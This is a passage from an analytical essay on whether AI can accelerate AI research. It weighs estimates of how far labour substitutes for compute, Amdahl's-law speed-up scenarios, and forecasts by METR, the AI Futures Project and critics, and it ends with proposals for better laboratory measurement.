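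By this test, the elasticity is 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. But testing an idea on a model close to the best available takes more computing power each year, because the best models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of such experiments in place of raw computing power, and the estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

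An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages double, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys 1,000 times as much of it per researcher. Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to computing power, so the 1,000-fold increase implies an elasticity of about 2.3. But suppose a frontier experiment also needs 1,000 times as much computing power as before. Each researcher still runs the same number of experiments, although an experiment now costs 100 times as much and wages have only doubled. The company has not replaced experiments with labour, so the elasticity is zero.

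Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first is also less stable than they suggest. When they calculated computing prices another way, the estimate fell to 0.89, which would make labour and computing power slight complements.

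Whitfill and Wu show that if the value is below 1, fixed computing power eventually stops better software from producing explosive growth, unless improvements become easier to find as software advances. But if improvements did become easier to find, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Davidson and Houlden's choice of exactly 1 avoids the limit from fixed computing power, so it is an important assumption, as they acknowledge.

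AI researchers' guesses suggest that computing power is less of a bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews for AI 2027 in which researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. With an elasticity of 1, that corresponds to a weight of only 22% on computing power. But few of them are likely to have tried working under such a limit at a modern laboratory.

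Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a company with fewer researchers and less time than today's laboratories but the same total computing power. They argue that if this company would make much less progress than today's laboratories, one with many automated researchers should make much more. That doesn't follow if labour and computing power are complements. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, a tenth of the labour would cut progress by 82%, while ten times the labour would less than double it.

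Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws on more recent evidence from METR's investigation of Anthropic. He argues that AI has already made progress about twice as fast by adding labour, which rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks. The AI Futures Project puts AI's own contribution at 1.7 times. If software accounts for half of progress, that estimate implies that software progress is 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. If labour and compute have equal weights, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them limits the software speedup to 2 times, and an elasticity of 0.25 limits it to 1.26 times.

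If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the gain in software progress is at most about 1.8 times. An elasticity of 0.5 could produce that gain, but 0.25 could not. Davidson's conclusion is reasonable if METR has measured the acceleration correctly, but it concerns only the bottleneck so far, and Davidson thinks computing power could still become a serious limit later.

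### Does the estimate from software releases carry over?

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25, which measures how well more code makes up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. It does not cover computing power. Its closest counterpart in AI research is the elasticity between tasks that AI does and tasks that people still do. The AI Futures Project's model sets that elasticity at about a third for coding tasks, and METR's simplified version sets it at zero, so assuming 0.25 would not be unusual.

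There are good reasons to expect something similar in research. Somebody has to check whether surprising results are real, decide which ones matter and choose the next experiment. An agent that writes a training program in ten minutes may then have to wait two weeks for the training to finish. Better software also takes time to have an effect because the laboratory has to train a new model with it. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in August, it forecast somewhat slower progress after automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also points to possible shortages of data and of the computing power needed to run AI researchers. A software team's release records would not show either shortage.

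However, AI is moving into those steps. The August update cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with checkable answers. The 0.25 estimate comes from autocomplete and depends on human effort staying the same at every later stage, which will no longer be true once AI does those stages too.

Anthropic's figures also fit badly with an elasticity of 0.25. By Kwa's formulas, researchers at that elasticity would have to code about 270 times as fast and spend 1.5% of their time coding to produce eight times as much code. Low-value code could explain the increase without such a large speedup, so the figures don't rule out strong complements. On balance, 0.25 is a plausible pessimistic assumption for partly automated research, but forecasters should not use it for the trade-off between labour and computing power, or for a laboratory that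 no longer needs human researchers.

### Why a small speed-up can come before a large one

Suppose AI does its share of research tasks 100 times as fast as people, and people spend all their time on the rest. By Amdahl's law, automating half the tasks only doubles research labour. The next table shows the overall progress that results from the extra labour at two elasticities of substitution between labour and computing power, under the same assumptions as before.

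| Tasks automated | Research labour | Overall progress, elasticity 1 | Overall progress, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 4.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 5.5 times | 1.5 times |

At an elasticity of 1, automating the last tenth of tasks adds more than automating the first nine-tenths. If a forecaster saw a speed-up of 1.2 and assumed that full automation would double the gain, the forecast would be far too low. At an elasticity of 0.5, full automation hardly matters because the laboratory has already run short of computing power. The two cases look the same when AI has automated half the tasks, so measurements from that stage can't show which case applies.

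*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI that the table combines. AI can get more research from each unit of computing power, and it can take over tasks that previously only people could do. When tasks are complements, speeding up the ones AI already does has little effect while people remain the bottleneck, but the bottleneck shrinks when AI takes over another human task. A tool that doubles agents' coding speed could do less for research than one that lets them judge whether an experiment worked.

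Full automation would speed up AI progress even without an ever-accelerating feedback loop. In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson assumes that computing power keeps growing, so the number and quality of automated researchers grow with it. Based on quick best guesses, Davidson estimates that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast.

People may keep doing the last human task even after AI can do it. Davidson and Houlden's scenario has no pauses for people to understand a result, check its safety or assess legal risks. A laboratory that requires a person to approve each major training run keeps a human bottleneck on purpose. METR's simplified model never reaches full automation, although its median forecast passes 99% in 2032.

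### Two positions from November 2026

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the AI Futures Project's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with AI that good and no human researchers would do better than one with the world's best researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish author, had given even odds of such an AI arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

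METR's report was the largest single reason for the change. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gives a date of July or September 2027, and extending self-reported gains in research labour gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, the median moved to February 2027. The median became later again when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

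The acceleration is a good reason to shorten forecasts, but the agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own figures. The February date comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and a model whose predictions were so far off may also be wrong about what happens next. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion. Davidson sees strong evidence that full automation will come sooner but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

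In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They favour studying and reforming such bottlenecks, for instance by finding out what prevents more testing by computer.

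They also doubt that we can learn much about automated research from success on tasks with checkable answers. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace researchers, but not that they failed to speed researchers up. A laboratory can benefit from an agent that makes training cheaper even if the agent can't write a publishable paper.

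The two groups partly disagree about different things. AI research could accelerate sharply even if hospitals, courts and most software companies take years to use the results. At Chen and Stratton's companies, faster coding led to slower review, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view of ordinary businesses. This is weaker evidence about AI laboratories, which can change their own procedures and run many experiments without outside approval. The two groups' disagreement about laboratories is over how soon AI can choose good problems and judge uncertain results. The published evidence isn't strong enough to support the AI Futures Project's precise dates, but slow adoption elsewhere is a poor reason to rule them out.

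### What to measure instead of lines of code

The most direct measure of software progress is how much less computing power a laboratory needs each year to reach the same level of capability. This measure does not depend on how much code was written. To find AI's contribution to that progress, forecasters also need to know how many researchers worked on it and how much computing power they had for experiments.

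Laboratories could also record how many hours of human work a typical experiment takes, from the first idea to a decision about the result, and how those hours are divided among the steps. METR suggests listing the tasks that become automated each year and giving older models the work that people now assign to newer ones. If coding time falls to almost nothing but total human time hardly changes, the remaining human steps are holding research back.

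Records of how long experiments wait for computing power, and how long finished ones wait for someone to interpret them, would help show whether hardware or people are the bottleneck. A laboratory could publish the ratio of the two waiting times without describing the experiments, so this might reveal fewer secrets than the material that Anthropic withheld from METR's public report.

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity. A laboratory could double some teams' computing power for experiments, double other teams' budgets for AI agents, double both for a third group and change nothing for a fourth. People who didn't know which team had received what would then judge the results. If extra agents helped only the teams that also had extra computing power, the two would be strong complements. The laboratory would have to repeat the trial as AI took over more tasks, because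 the elasticity could change.

Outsiders can't do most of this themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that there isn't enough evidence to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Almost all the useful information comes from what companies choose to release, and recent transparency laws don't focus on these measures.
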